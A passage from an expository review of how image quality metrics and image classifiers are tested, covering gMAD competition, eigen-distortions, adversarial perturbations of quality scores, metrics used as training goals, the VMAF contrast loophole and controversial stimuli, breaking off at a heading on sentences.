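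A metric can be strong on one measure and weak on the other because aggressiveness depends on the images to which the metric itself gives extreme scores, while resistance depends on the images to which its opponents do. For example, a metric might be accurate except on badly darkened photographs, to which it gives middling scores. Those photographs will seldom be its highest or lowest in an opponent's bin, so its attacks will mostly succeed. When it defends, however, they will be in its middle bins with much better pictures, so every opponent that scores dark photographs low will produce a pair that refutes it.

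Something similar happened in a contest among four models that predict how beautiful a photograph is. Ma and colleagues drew 36 pairs from a pool of more than 170,000 images and showed them to 30 people. A neural network called Kong16 came second in aggressiveness and last in resistance, by only 0.001. Its low resistance score came mostly from its matchup with the overall winner, Jin16, where its resistance was 0.42.

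The last step combines all the pairwise results into one number per metric. With $x_{ij}$ standing for either measure, Ma and colleagues choose the numbers $\mu_i$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\log\Phi(\mu_i-\mu_j)$$

subject to their adding up to zero. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning, much as the Bradley–Terry formula does.

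### Sixteen metrics and 94,880 distorted images

For the main experiment, the researchers collected 4,744 high-quality photographs of people, animals, plants, landscapes, cities, objects and vehicles. They applied JPEG compression, JPEG2000 compression, white noise and blur to each photograph, at five strengths per distortion, which made 94,880 distorted images. Comparing every pair of these would take 4.5 billion judgments.

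The study compared four full-reference metrics and twelve no-reference metrics, and those that needed training were trained on LIVE. Thirty-one people judged the 1,440 pairs by moving a slider from −100 (left image better) to 100 (right image better), with −20 to 20 labelled "uncertain". They worked in four sessions of at most 30 minutes, which allows about five seconds per pair. The researchers excluded one person whose scores were too often outliers, along with 1.4% of everyone else's scores.

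MS-SSIM came first on both measures. Full-reference metrics generally did better than no-reference ones, as expected, since they have access to the original image, but a no-reference metric, CORNIA, came second. The next best no-reference metrics were NIQE and IL-NIQE, which measure how far an image departs from the usual statistics of undistorted photographs and don't learn from human ratings. Metrics that were easily refuted by aggressive attackers also tended to be poor attackers.

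The six lowest-ranked metrics were all no-reference metrics that used machine learning to fit human ratings. One of them, BRISQUE, has a rank correlation of 0.939 with human ratings on LIVE, compared with 0.907 for NIQE, according to *SHAMISA* (Naseri and Wang, 2026). (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.) But NIQE ranked well ahead of BRISQUE on the larger pool. Ma and colleagues suggest that the metrics fitted to human ratings overfitted because there were too few rated images to represent real photographs.

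PSNR finished above SSIM in the 2016 ranking, although SSIM had beaten MSE in the 2008 contest and PSNR is just MSE on a logarithmic scale, so it ranks images identically. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests differed. The 2008 version of SSIM gave more weight to detailed patches, and both images in each 2008 pair came from the same photograph. The 2016 ranking also reflects contests against fifteen opponents rather than one.

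Ma and colleagues then compared gMAD with the usual test, which ranks metrics by their average squared error against human ratings. They ranked the 16 metrics both ways on CSIQ, a database of 866 distorted images with human ratings. The rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.95 for aggressiveness and 0.94 for resistance. However, the gMAD rankings on CSIQ and on the large pool correlated at only 0.62 for aggressiveness and 0.73 for resistance, so a gMAD ranking depends a good deal on the pool. The number of bins mattered much less. Rankings from a single low-quality bin, which needs 240 pairs, correlated with the full rankings at 0.93 for aggressiveness and 0.89 for resistance.

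### Classifiers, which give labels instead of scores

An image classifier labels what is in a picture, so it produces no quality scores to sort into bins. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method by choosing single images on which two classifiers give very different labels. Here, MAD stands for "maximum discrepancy".

Counting every disagreement equally would treat a confusion between two ducks like a confusion between a chihuahua and a watermelon. The researchers instead measured how far apart the two labels are in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. The distance is the sum of the weights along the shortest path $\mathcal{P}$ between the labels:

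$$d(f_1(x),f_2(x))=\sum_{e\in\mathcal{P}}w(e),\qquad w(e)\propto 2^{-l}$$

where $l$ is the depth of the upper end of each link $e$. Links near the top of the tree weigh most, so labels that part ways at a general level are far apart. A drake and an American coot, both water birds, are 0.0037 apart, while a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart.

The researchers compared eleven classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 168,000 unlabelled pictures from Flickr. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they considered only the pictures on which both were at least 80% confident, and took the 30 with the largest distance, allowing at most three with the same predicted label. Five graduate students then answered a yes-or-no question about each of the two predicted labels for each of the 1,650 pictures.

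Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the pictures, and both were wrong on 13.6%. Both were right on the remaining 32.9%, typically because the picture contained two objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. Labelling those pictures revealed no errors, and a tester can reduce this wasted effort by keeping only pictures with one obvious subject.

The final ranking had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by ImageNet accuracy (the ranks in the published table give 0.87). But PNASNet-5-Large fell from third to seventh, and VGG16BN, an older design with 73.4% accuracy on ImageNet, finished above ResNet101, which has 77.4%. With 30 pictures per pair of classifiers, a shift of one place could easily be chance.

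Picking the largest disagreements tends to produce many versions of the same mistake. *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2021) applied the method to programs that label every pixel of an image. The unrestricted search kept returning large objects from the same few categories, and limits on category and size produced more varied failures.

### Retraining metrics on the pairs that refuted them

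Pairs that refute a metric also show what it still has to learn, so Wang and Ma (2020) used them as training data in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment* ("blind" means no-reference). Their model was a small neural network already trained on four rated databases. They found the pairs by comparing it with nine full-reference metrics on a pool of 100,000 images with 25 kinds of distortion.

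Fifteen people rated the selected images. Wang and Ma trained the model on these ratings and the old data, then searched again for pairs on which the retrained model and its opponents disagreed. They did this twice and kept a third set of images for testing only. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, measured on each set before the model had trained on it.

| Selected images | Model's training on earlier sets | Model | Best of the nine opponents |
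|---|---|---|---|
| First set | None | 0.633 | 0.814 |
| Second set | First set | 0.818 | 0.730 |
| Third set | First and second sets | 0.813 | 0.773 |

After one round of retraining, the model was more accurate than all nine opponents on the images where they disagreed, even though the opponents had access to the original images. For example, the model initially scored a severely darkened photograph 76 out of 100. A similar photograph in the second set scored 57 before that round and 36 after it. The second round brought no further gain, and Wang and Ma suspect that the model had begun to overfit the selected images.

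The three rows of the table are different tests, because each set contains images chosen against a different version of the model. The benefit is harder to see on fixed test sets. After two rounds, the model's rank correlation on the TID2013 database had risen from 0.822 to 0.828, but a copy that trained longer on the old data reached 0.835. The results on the other three databases were also close, and Wang and Ma concluded that extra training on old data explained most of the improvement there. On KonIQ-10k, a collection of real photographs with no artificial distortions, the rank correlation rose from 0.403 to 0.533. That is a better sign of general improvement, although they did not report a KonIQ-10k result for the copy trained only on old data.

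Real photographs have no undistorted original, so a tester cannot use full-reference metrics as opponents. In *Troubleshooting Blind Image Quality Models in the Wild*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) made opponents from the model under test. They pruned it in 18 ways, deleting some of its connections or filters each time, then averaged random groups of eight pruned copies to form 120 opponents. Earlier research on classifiers had found that pruning does the most harm on rare and difficult images. Images on which the full and pruned models disagree are therefore likely to be ones the full model never learned well.

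The target, a leading no-reference model called UNIQUE, had a rank correlation of 0.862 with human ratings on the KonIQ-10k test images. On 1,184 pairs that the researchers selected from 100,000 real photographs, it scored 0.570. Retraining did not raise that figure on the next selection, where it scored 0.553, but the opponents had been retrained as well and may have become better at exposing errors. A direct contest between the three versions of the model is more telling:

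| Version | Aggressiveness | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.833 | −0.053 |
| After one round | 1.366 | 0.019 |
| After two rounds | 1.467 | 0.034 |

Nearly all of the gain in aggressiveness came from the first round, as in the 2020 study.

The 2021 study also tested whether gMAD finds failures more efficiently than other ways of choosing images. Each method picked 200 images from 11,125 smartphone photographs with known ratings. UNIQUE's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.729 on a random 200, 0.137 on gMAD's 200, and 0.180 on the 200 picked by the best of four other selection methods. So gMAD is good at finding errors, but only slightly better than the runner-up. Neither study retrained a model on an equal number of randomly chosen images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the choice of images and how much from having more human ratings.

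### Current use, and failures that no pool contains

Researchers still use gMAD to present new metrics, often in a reduced form, and others have adapted the selection step to reward models. Naseri and Wang compared their no-reference metric SHAMISA with only one other, ARNIQA, on the same 94,880 images. With SHAMISA as the defender, the largest gaps between ARNIQA's scores were 3.1 in the lowest bin and 4.2 in the highest. With the roles reversed, SHAMISA's scores differed by 8.7 and 8.3. Naseri and Wang took this as a sign that SHAMISA is more consistent, but nobody rated the pairs, and ARNIQA's gaps could also be small because it fails to register differences that people would notice.

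*HIFC-IQA* (2026) likewise compares its metric with one rival on a handful of example pairs, which the researchers judged by eye. *Viewport-Unaware Blind Omnidirectional Image Quality Assessment* (2026), which covers 360-degree images, used existing human ratings to judge the pairs. The images in pairs chosen using rival metrics to test the new one differed by at most 0.4 in average rating, while those in pairs chosen using the new metric to test its rivals differed by more than 1.2.

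Selection, like synthesis, misses errors that the competing models share. VGG16BN and ResNet34, two of the classifiers in the 2020 contest, give the same wrong label to 3,149 of the 7,500 pictures in ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. Selection is also limited to failures present in the pool, while synthesis is not. The 94,880 images have only four kinds of distortion, so no contest on them could have exposed the overrated dark photographs that Wang and Ma found in a pool with 25 kinds.

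Singh and colleagues' tests of underwater image metrics are another example. The published sets of rated underwater photographs contain only the output of existing enhancement methods. The researchers made a cruder edit by raising the colour saturation, sharpening the picture and boosting its local contrast. UCIQE, one of the two most common metrics in the field, scored this edit above the enhancement that people liked best in 95% of the scenes tested from one of those sets. In a separate study with 20 raters, UCIQE scored the edited photograph higher in 91% of the pairs where most raters had rejected it. A search confined to the published images could not have found these failures, because the published sets did not include the edited photographs.

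## 2017 to 2026: Optimizing images against a single quality metric

Singh and colleagues refuted UCIQE with hand-made image edits, using human viewers instead of the second metric that MAD competition requires. Since 2017, other researchers have tested single metrics in much the same way, usually with an optimizer making the edits.

Such a test can expose two failures. The score can change although the picture looks the same, which mostly makes the score misleading. The score can also rise while the picture gets worse. This second failure matters more when the metric serves as a training goal, because training pushes a system towards whatever scores well, which here means worse pictures.

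### The changes a model predicts people will notice most and least

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested how well vision models predict which small changes to a photograph people can see. Their models turn the pixels of an image $x$ into a list of responses $f(x)$, comparable to the firing rates of nerve cells, and every response carries random noise of the same strength. A change to the image should be visible if it shifts the responses by more than the noise does. The Fisher information matrix measures this shift, and for these models it is

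$$J=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

where $\partial f/\partial x$ lists how fast each response changes with each pixel. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) explains why this matrix limits what an observer can detect. The observer has to estimate the image from noisy responses, and no unbiased estimate can have a covariance smaller than $J^{-1}$. In directions where the estimate is very uncertain, a large change can go unnoticed.

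The most extreme predictions come from the eigenvectors of $J$, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. If $\lambda$ is the stretching factor, or eigenvalue, the smallest detectable change in that direction is at least

$$T=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

where $\beta$ depends on the noise. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the change the model predicts people will notice most easily, and the one with the smallest is the change they should notice least.

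For an image of two pixels, a model might have two responses, one equal to three times the sum of the pixels and the other to their difference. The eigenvalue is then 18 for brightening both pixels together and 2 for brightening one while darkening the other. The model therefore predicts that the second change must be $\sqrt{18/2}=3$ times as large as the first for a viewer to notice it.

For a grey photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, $J$ has about 69 billion entries, but a program can multiply it by an image without writing it out. Berardino and colleagues start from white noise, multiply it by $J$, rescale the result and repeat. In the two-pixel example, each round multiplies the first direction by 18 and the second by 2, so the first soon dominates. To find the other extreme, they subtract the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of $J$ and run the procedure again. The eigenvalues 18 and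 2 become 0 and −16, so the second direction now dominates.

For each model, the researchers computed the distortions it predicted would be most and least noticeable in six photographs. On each trial, a person saw the original and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. After 120 trials per distortion, the researchers estimated the strength at which the person was right 75% of the time. A model did well if this strength was much higher for its least noticeable distortion than for its most noticeable one. MSE was the baseline because it rates all distortions of the same size as equally visible.

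The first model was VGG16, a deep network trained to recognize objects. Engineers often use its internal responses to measure how similar two pictures look. Its early layers predicted human thresholds better than its later ones. The distortions that the later layers predicted would be most noticeable were easy to see, but the ones they predicted would be least noticeable were generally easy to see too.

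Berardino and colleagues then fitted several models to TID-2008, a database of human ratings of distorted images. A generic four-layer network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings on images kept out of training, a reweighted VGG16 reached 0.84, and a model of the early visual system with only 12 parameters reached 0.82. Nineteen people then viewed the distortions, and the 12-parameter model predicted their thresholds substantially better than either network, despite its lower correlation with the ratings. Even a cut-down version of it, with a correlation of 0.74, predicted them better than both networks. The versions that did well all included local gain control, which divides each response by the activity around it, as cells in the visual system do.

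The test covers only two directions per image out of hundreds of thousands, so a model could be right about both and wrong about the rest. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that the test cannot separate two models whose extreme distortions are similar, however much they differ elsewhere.

### Moving the score without changing the picture

A no-reference metric outputs a single number, so its Fisher matrix has only one eigenvalue above zero. The corresponding eigenvector points along the gradient of the score, and according to the metric, small changes in every other direction are invisible. In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) reversed the test by looking for changes that people cannot see and measuring how far the score moved.

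The difficulty lies in the words "cannot see". Attacks on image classifiers usually just cap the change to each pixel, which is enough because a slightly noisy cat is still a cat. But a slightly noisy photograph is a worse photograph, and a metric that marks it down is right to do so. No formula reliably predicts which changes people will notice, either. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a full-reference metric $D$ as a rough guide and left the final decision to people. For an original image $x_0$ with human rating $q_0$, they searched for the image $x$ that maximizes

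$$-D(x,x_0)+\lambda\left(f(x)-q_0\right)^2$$

where $f$ is the metric under test. A small $\lambda$ keeps the image close to the original, and a large one moves the score further at the risk of visible damage.

They tested four no-reference metrics (BRISQUE, CORNIA, Ma19 and UNIQUE) on 12 images from the LIVE database, with four choices of $D$ and 32 values of $\lambda$, which makes 6,144 altered images. Fifteen people viewed altered images and their originals one after the other, for one second each with a grey screen in between, and said whether the two looked different. An altered image passed if people failed to distinguish it from the original 75% of the time. For each combination of metric, image and $D$, the researchers kept the passing image whose score changed the most, which gave 192 images.

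On the 12 originals, all four metrics ranked the images much as people did, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. When the researchers added the 12 copies altered to attack a metric, its correlation fell to between −0.18 and 0.24. Nearly all the pixel changes were smaller than 4 grey levels out of 255. Half of each test set was worst cases, so these figures don't measure accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they show that none of the four designs is stable. The scores of UNIQUE, a deep network trained on six rated databases, were the easiest to change, whichever $D$ the researchers used.

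The altered images mostly caused errors only in the metric they targeted. When the researchers scored them with the other metrics, the rank correlation stayed above 0.72 in 47 of 48 combinations. Comparing scores with a second metric of different design would therefore have flagged most of them.

How much this matters depends on how the metric is used. If a score decides which of several competing products wins, a contestant could gain an undeserved lead by adding an invisible pattern to its images. A network that learned to add such patterns in training would still produce good-looking pictures, but training doesn't stop when people begin to notice the patterns. When Zhang and colleagues removed the guide $D$ and maximized each metric alone, all four metrics gave higher scores to pictures with obvious, annoying distortions.

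### Metrics as training goals

In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) looked for the second failure in ordinary engineering tasks. They first tested 17 full-reference metrics. Starting from noise or a JPEG copy, a program altered the picture to match a reference photograph as closely as possible, as measured by one metric. The score improved substantially every time, but with many of the metrics, the final picture looked worse than the starting picture.

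This can happen because a metric that discards information may give a perfect score to a picture that doesn't match the reference. *Image Quality Assessment in the Modern Age* (Ma and Fang, 2021) calls this an embarrassing and common design flaw. GMSD, for example, compares the strength of local edges in the two pictures and measures how much the similarity varies from place to place. Severe damage that is the same everywhere produces zero variation, which is GMSD's best possible score. Newer metrics can avoid the flaw. *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data* (Ohayon, Fiquet et al., 2025) derives a metric from unrated images and proves that its distance is zero only for identical signals. But that property alone does not make a metric a good training goal, since the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pixel differences, has it too.

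For the main experiment, Ding and colleagues kept 11 metrics and used each to train four networks, one per task: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging a picture fourfold in each dimension, and compressing it to about a quarter of a bit per pixel. They trained all 44 networks first with MAE and then with the assigned metric. Twenty-five people compared 4,400 pairs of results from 20 photographs, with the original in view.

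In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric got the best average score on that metric, so bad pictures were due to the metric rather than to failed optimization. People preferred the results of MS-SSIM and MAE for removing noise. On the other three tasks they preferred LPIPS and DISTS, which compare pictures using the internal responses of VGG networks. Many metrics that predict the ratings in image databases very well produced worse pictures than MAE. MS-SSIM, which predicts those ratings far better than MAE does, had no statistically significant advantage over MAE on any task.

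So the metrics' ranking on fixed test sets was a poor guide. For each metric, the table shows its rank correlation with human ratings on TID2013, a standard database, and how often it agreed with viewers about which of two network outputs was better (chance is 50%).

| Metric | TID2013 | Noise removal | Blur removal | Enlargement | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.889 | 52% | 47% | 49% | 58% |
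| FSIM | 0.851 | 52% | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 60% | 79% | 70% | 83% |
| GMSD | 0.823 | 42% | 45% | 47% | 57% |
| MS-SSIM | 0.816 | 62% | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| LPIPS | 0.670 | 66% | 79% | 77% | 83% |

LPIPS has the lowest correlation in the table but was among the two best metrics on three of the four tasks, while VSI has the highest correlation but performed close to chance. Part of the reason is that the outputs include images optimized for each metric, which that metric ranks too high. VSI, FSIM and GMSD also share the weakness of relying heavily on edge strength, and networks trained on them added ripples along edges that imitate the right statistics. PSNR, the logarithmic form of MSE, agreed with viewers more often than any of these three on all four tasks.

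Optimizing for MAE or MS-SSIM produced blurry images, because the safest guess at a missing detail is an average of all the possibilities. Optimizing for the visual information fidelity metric (VIF) exaggerated contrast, which later became a problem for Netflix. Ding and colleagues describe such pictures as "type I" adversarial examples, in which the picture changes a great deal and loses quality but still scores high on the metric. Type II examples are tiny, invisible changes that cause a model to make errors.

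The exact ranking warrants caution because the four researchers who ran the comparison also designed DISTS, though LPIPS comes from another group and did about as well. They also note that the particular artifacts depend on the network and on how training starts. The contrast with the eigen-distortion results is harder to dismiss. In those results, a model of early vision with local gain control beat VGG16 at predicting which faint changes people see. In this comparison, networks trained on NLPD, a metric built on similar principles, produced blurry pictures, while those trained on VGG-based metrics did best. Predicting which faint changes people can see is evidently a different task from predicting which of two visibly imperfect pictures they will prefer.

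### Guiding the enhancement of real photographs

Only no-reference metrics can guide the repair of real photographs, which have no undistorted original. In *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether any of them can do this well. Directly maximizing the score spoiled textures and colours, as it had in 2022. Adding a penalty for departing from the starting picture did not help, because the picture didn't visibly improve when the score was given little weight and developed artifacts when it was given more.

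What did help was to restrict the search to plausible photographs. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. The researchers used a reversible version, which can also recover the noise pattern $z$ behind an existing photograph. They then adjusted $z$ instead of the pixels, to minimize

$$D_0\left(h(z),x_0\right)-\lambda\,q\left(h(z)\right)$$

where $h(z)$ is the picture the diffusion model generates from $z$, $x_0$ the damaged photograph and $q$ the metric's score. $D_0$ compares the two pictures after shrinking them from 512 by 512 pixels to 16 by 16, so it fixes the overall layout and colours and leaves the detail free.

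They did this with eight metrics on 500 photographs. For each of the 28 pairs of metrics, they used the selection idea behind gMAD and chose the 20 photographs on which the two outputs differed most, with some allowance for variety. Twenty-five people each made all 560 comparisons.

LIQE ranked first as a guide for optimizing images and also had the highest correlation with human ratings on SPAQ, a database of smartphone photographs. NIQE ranked last on both measures. CLIPIQA+ was second by correlation (0.855) but sixth as a guide, often leaving pictures almost unchanged, while HyperIQA was seventh by correlation (0.776) and fourth as a guide. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.62. The gaps between guides were large enough that, on the fitted scale, viewers would prefer LIQE's output to CLIPIQA+'s about 91% of the time.

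UNIQUE finished third of the eight, although in 2022 it had been the easiest of four metrics to mislead with invisible changes. A metric that is sensitive to invisible changes can evidently still work as an optimization goal if the search cannot exploit that sensitivity. However, much of the result is due to the diffusion model, and the ranking describes the metrics as used with that generator. Even with the diffusion model, maximizing LIQE alone, without $D_0$, shifted the colours of a photograph away from the original. People compared the outputs only with one another, so the ranking does not show how often enhancement improved the photograph.

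### VMAF and the contrast slider

The most prominent industrial case involves VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), a full-reference metric that Netflix published for judging compressed video. It combines several simpler measures, including VIF, through a model fitted to human ratings, and normally gives a score from 0 to 100. Engineers use it to compare video compression programs, or codecs. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) describes noticing during such comparisons that the score reacted to contrast. The paper then searches for colour and contrast adjustments that raise the score, with similar results on three versions of the metric.

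Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo, explains the cause. VIF estimates how much of the original signal survives in each small region, using a gain $g$ that compares local contrast with the original. Compression blurs detail and makes $g$ less than 1. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 makes it 1.5. If the change adds no noise, the region's VIF is

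$$\frac{\log_2(1+g^2S)}{\log_2(1+S)}$$

where $S$ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise in the viewer's visual system. For $S=15$, an exact copy scores 1 and the high-contrast version 1.28, as if it contained more of the original than the original does. A second component, which measures lost detail, has a special rule for contrast enhancement with a similar effect.

Li's remedy was a version called NEG, for "no enhancement gain", which caps $g$ at 1 and limits the second component in the same way. The memo gives scores for one frame of a test video, without the usual ceiling of 100:

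| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast raised by histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed in a mode tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last two rows come from libaom, an encoder to which Google had added the tuned mode. The tuned version ranks higher under VMAF and lower under NEG. Li found that the cap left the correlation with human ratings unchanged on two sets of rated videos with ordinary compression. Li meant this as reassurance, but it also means that neither set could have revealed the problem.

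NEG caps the credit for both good and bad enhancement, because a codec comparison should measure compression alone. Li accepts that moderate sharpening and added contrast can please viewers, but says that VMAF overrates them when engineers overdo it.

VMAF NEG is also only partly effective. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) measured how much common editing filters could raise the scores from each version. One contrast filter raised VMAF by as much as 63%. Sharpening combined with brightness correction raised NEG by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%, with increases of more than 5% in 15 of 22 videos. Viewers mostly rated the videos with raised VMAF scores as equal to the originals or worse.

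Netflix released a new version of VMAF in June 2026. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *VMAF v1* that the old version tended to score blocky high-resolution video above cleaner video at a lower resolution, partly because it measured lost detail but not added damage. The new version measures both. It also has NEG on by default, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of the announcement.

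## 2019 to 2023: Images and sentences built so that two models give opposite answers

A search against a single metric needs a stand-in for human judgment while it runs, such as the full-reference metric that Zhang and colleagues used. A search for inputs on which two models disagree doesn't need one. To find out which neural networks classify images the way people do, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, built images that one classifier confidently labels as a 7 and another as a 3. Ordinary test images help little with that question. Two of the classifiers in the study have error rates of 0.24% and 0.47% on the standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, so they can disagree on at most 71 of those digits.

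In MAD competition, a lack of preference among viewers is hard to interpret. A controversial stimulus avoids this problem because it is a single input to which two models give confident, incompatible answers, so any human answer contradicts at least one of them. For example, if one model classifies an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, the second is wrong if people see a 7, and both are wrong if people see no digit.

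### A score for disagreement

Let $y_a$ be the label that model A should give and $y_b$ the label that model B should give, say 7 and 3. If $p_A(y_a\mid x)$ is the probability, according to model A, that image $x$ contains a 7, the controversiality score is

$$c(x)=\min\left\{p_A(y_a\mid x),\;1-p_A(y_b\mid x),\;p_B(y_b\mid x),\;1-p_B(y_a\mid x)\right\}$$

The score is high only when model A assigns a high probability to 7 and a low one to 3, while model B does the opposite. Most classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among the labels, so the first and third terms would be enough for them. Golan and colleagues gave each label its own independent probability, because a person may see two digits in a picture or none.

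They take the minimum because all four conditions have to hold at once. Suppose both models are certain of a 7 and rule out a 3. The four terms are then 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5 even though the models agree completely, but their minimum is 0. If A instead gives 0.95 to the 7 and 0.10 to the 3, and B gives 0.90 to the 3 and 0.20 to the 7, the terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, so the score is 0.80. The researchers counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

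A plain minimum is awkward to climb, since only the smallest term affects it, and probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes in the image. The search therefore maximizes a smooth version:

$$-\log\left(e^{-\alpha l_1}+e^{-\alpha l_2}+e^{-\alpha l_3}+e^{-\alpha l_4}\right)$$

Here $l_1$ to $l_4$ are the four terms converted to logits. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at $p=0.5$ and has no upper or lower limit. With $\alpha=1$, all four terms influence how the image changes, and the term with the lowest logit has the most influence. For logits of −2, 0, 1 and 3, the shares of influence are 84%, 11%, 4% and 1%. With $\alpha=10$, the term with logit −2 has practically all the influence.

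The search starts from an image of random pixels and follows the gradient until the score stops rising, first with $\alpha=1$, then 10, then 100. For the digits, Golan and colleagues had to estimate the gradient by brightening and darkening each of the 784 pixels, because one of their models has no formula for the gradient. If an image's final score was below 0.85, they tried again from new noise, up to five times. Some combinations of models and digits never reached a score of 0.75. The search must fail if both models associate exactly the same images with the two labels. An advantage of starting from noise is that any recognizable shape in the result must come from the models.

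### No correct label needed during the search

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Golan and colleagues treat it as a special case of a controversial stimulus, one on which a model disagrees with the adjudicator. In principle, a search for one needs the adjudicator's verdict at every step, but having people label 373 versions of each image is impractical. Attackers usually assume instead that very small pixel changes leave the correct label unchanged.

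That assumption is safe for tiny changes, but a larger change may really turn a 7 into a 3, and a model that then labels it a 3 is correct. The assumption can also fail within the permitted distance, since people have edited images by hand to show something different without exceeding it. A model that keeps its old label on such an image is wrong but still passes the usual robustness test.

When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the search needs only their outputs. The adjudicator judges just the finished image, once, so a tester can use a slow and expensive adjudicator, such as a panel of people.

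Like MAD competition, the method misses errors that both models share. If everyone reads an image as a 7 but both models label it a 3 with 99% confidence, the image is an adversarial example for each model. But a search for an image that A labels 7 and B labels 3 gives it a score of at most 0.01, so the search moves away from it. Golan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite earlier research in which different networks misclassified the same altered images.

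### Digits and small photographs

The first experiment compared nine models trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of small grey images. Six were discriminative, meaning they learn only to map images to labels. Two of these also received adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Two other models were generative, meaning they learn what images of each digit look like and choose the digit that best accounts for the picture. One, ABS (analysis by synthesis), has a separate neural network for each digit, while the other, Gaussian KDE, just compares pixels with those of the training images. The ninth model scored each digit by how well a discriminative network could redraw the image as that digit.

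Golan and colleagues chose 20 synthetic images for each of the 36 pairs of models, 720 in all, and added 100 ordinary test images. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. A model's result is the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings, averaged over people.

People do not agree perfectly, so no single set of predictions can match all of them. The noise ceiling is the best match that these differences allow, and the researchers estimated a lower and an upper bound for it. For the lower bound, they correlated each person's ratings with the average ratings of everyone else. A perfect model should do at least this well. For the upper bound, they computed the one set of ratings with the highest average correlation with all participants.

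ABS had the highest correlation, 0.699 over all 820 images, but it and the other eight models were significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling. Images found by searching for disagreement between two discriminative models usually looked like static, which refuted both models. One discriminative model had been trained on scrambled digits, letters and patches of photographs as examples of "no digit", but it still assigned digits to images in which people saw none. When the search paired a discriminative model with a generative one, the image was almost always a recognizable digit, and people's judgments matched the generative model's output.

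The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, horse and truck. The researchers synthesized 20 images for each of the 21 possible pairs of seven models, then mixed these 420 images with 60 ordinary ones. They ran the experiment twice, with new images and 30 new people each time, and the results were virtually identical. ABS reportedly doesn't work on photographs, so they replaced it with JEM-20, a hybrid that learns both to label images and to model what images look like. JEM-20 had the highest overall correlation, 0.434, but every model was again below the noise ceiling.

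The rankings change a great deal when the synthetic and ordinary images are scored separately. The last two columns give correlations with human ratings.

| Task | Model | Type | Error on standard test | Synthetic images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ABS | Generative | 1.00% | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Digits | Gaussian KDE | Generative | 3.21% | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Digits | CapsuleNet | Discriminative | 0.24% | 0.439 | 0.921 |
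| Digits | Small VGG | Discriminative | 0.47% | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| Photographs | JEM-20 | Hybrid | 9.71% | 0.351 | 0.827 |
| Photographs | Engstrom $\ell_\infty$ | Adversarially trained | 12.97% | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Photographs | VGG-16 | Discriminative | 4.37% | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Photographs | Wide-Resnet | Discriminative | 6.22% | 0.162 | 0.795 |

On ordinary digits, the two generative models were the worst of the nine. CapsuleNet, which had the lowest error on the standard test, was second from last on synthetic digits. VGG-16 was the best of the seven models on ordinary photographs and third from last on synthetic ones. The overall winners came first largely because seven-eighths of the images in both experiments were synthetic, and other models would have won with mostly ordinary images. Golan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of image reveal "complementary facets" of how closely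 a model matches people, and that a true model of human vision would have led on both.

The results also suggest that human recognition may have a generative component. The cleanest evidence is the comparison of JEM-20 with Wide-Resnet, since the two have the same architecture. JEM-20's correlation on synthetic images is more than twice as high, though it also takes 20 extra steps to refine its answer to each image. On those images, JEM-20 did not do significantly better than the adversarially trained networks, which have no generative part.

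In pilot runs for the second experiment, some participants rated every category at zero whenever an image was not natural. So the researchers told participants that each image contained a hint of at least one category, and offered a bonus for spotting the hard ones. This made the ratings more informative but discouraged "none of these", the answer that refutes both models.

### Changing sentences one word at a time

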